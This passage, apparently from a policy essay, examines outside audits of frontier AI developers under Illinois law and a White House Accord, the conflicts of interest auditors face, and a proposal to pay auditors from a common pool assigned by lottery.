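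Law firms describe the audit's scope slightly differently. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says the auditor examines whether the developer complied with the law and assesses its internal controls for doing so. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes an examination of the models' risks and the measures against them. The difference matters because, under Skadden's narrower reading, an auditor might confirm that a chief executive approved a risk assessment, as the company's framework requires, without asking whether he should have approved it.

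The public will see only a high-level summary of the audit report, which the developer must publish within 30 days of receiving the report. The developer must keep the full version for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards, but DLA Piper (2026) found nothing in the law that explicitly entitles a state body to read it. A state official who suspected that a summary was too favorable might need to go to court to see the full report.

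| Outside check | Main question | Rule on financial interests | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's external review | Is the risk assessment sound? | None allowed for the organisation, the reviewers or their superiors | A written report without confidential details |
| Anthropic's annual procedural review | Did the company follow its main procedures? | The RSP sets none for this review | The RSP does not promise publication |
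| White House Accord auditor | Do the internal controls work? | Must be independent; Mascellino reports no further test | No publication date announced |
| Illinois auditor, from 2028 | Did the developer comply with the law? | None allowed in either direction, apart from a fee that does not depend on the result | A high-level summary |

None of these outsiders decides whether the company may release a model.

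### What outsiders stand to lose

An auditor with no stock can still lose money by displeasing a developer. Suppose an audit brings in $10 million a year, and a harsh report would lower the chance of keeping the client from 90% to 60%. The report would then cost the auditor an expected $3 million of next year's revenue. The Illinois rule on payment does not prevent this, because this year's fee is the same whatever the auditor finds.

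Anthropic's policy addresses this problem by advising against choosing a team that relies "entirely" on repeat work from AI developers for its income and standing. That wording would still allow a firm that gets 90% of its income from AI developers and the rest from banks. A numerical limit, such as letting reviewers get no more than a fifth of their income from AI developers, would be easier to enforce, but it would exclude many of the specialists who know most about the subject.

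A nonprofit that relies on donations, as METR does, doesn't need a fee from the developer but still needs access. Its work is valuable because it sees data that other people don't, and the developer can decline to invite it back. It might soften a sentence or two of its report in the hope of checking the next model, and that might even be right if nobody else would check it. Its donors could also have a stake in the developer, since Anthropic's employees have promised a great deal of stock to charity.

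Individual reviewers also have careers to think about. A reviewer who earns $250,000 might hope to join a lab one day for about the $1.5 million in stock that OpenAI gave its average employee in 2025. If a critical report makes that job five percentage points less likely, it costs her an expected $75,000 in stock for each year she would have worked there. She owns no shares, so this conflict would not appear on a disclosure form that covers only investments.

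A waiting period would help, and an AI reviewer could promise not to work for a developer for a year after reviewing it. American accounting law already makes it hard for a member of an audit team to move straight into a senior financial post at the client, because her old firm can't audit the client if she left the firm too recently. If a reviewer feared that rival developers would also see her as a troublemaker, the promise would need to cover them too, and fewer good people would then want to be reviewers. A review organisation could also pay its staff well enough that they don't think of the job as a way into a lab.

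### Paying auditors from a common pool

The fee is the easiest of these conflicts to remove. Suppose the six companies in the Accord each paid $10 million a year into a common fund, and an administrator assigned six approved auditors to them by lottery. Each auditor would get one client and $10 million regardless of what it had written the year before, so a harsh report would no longer cost it an expected $3 million.

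The Gujarat reform combined a pool like this with repeat measurements by independent engineers, so nobody knows how well a common pool works by itself. Nobody has compared the two ways of paying for AI audits either.

A yearly lottery would also waste what auditors learn about a developer. An auditor who needs four months to understand a developer's systems would spend a third of each year learning. Three-year terms would reduce that to about a ninth of the term. The developer should not be able to end a term early, since it could then dismiss an auditor for a harsh report.

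Developers could fairly object to the lottery on security grounds, because it forces them to show their secrets to a firm they did not choose and that may later audit a rival. They could be allowed to reject one auditor without giving a reason, but with only six auditors, more rejections would soon amount to letting them choose their own. If only two or three firms turn out to be competent, the lottery will hardly matter, and the fund might do more good by paying to train new auditors.

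The pool also needs an administrator. If the developers choose one, an auditor no longer needs to please its own client but may still need to please the developers as a group. In a voluntary scheme, a developer could leave after a bad report and take its $10 million with it. A compulsory levy would prevent that, and a public body would choose who may join the pool. Illinois has each developer hire its own auditor, so the state would have to change its law to adopt this system.

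A pool would also make it cheap to check the auditors, as engineers did in Gujarat. A second firm could repeat a random fifth of the first firm's tests without warning. Where no test can settle a question, the second firm could write its own opinion from the same evidence before reading the first firm's, and the administrator could publish both.
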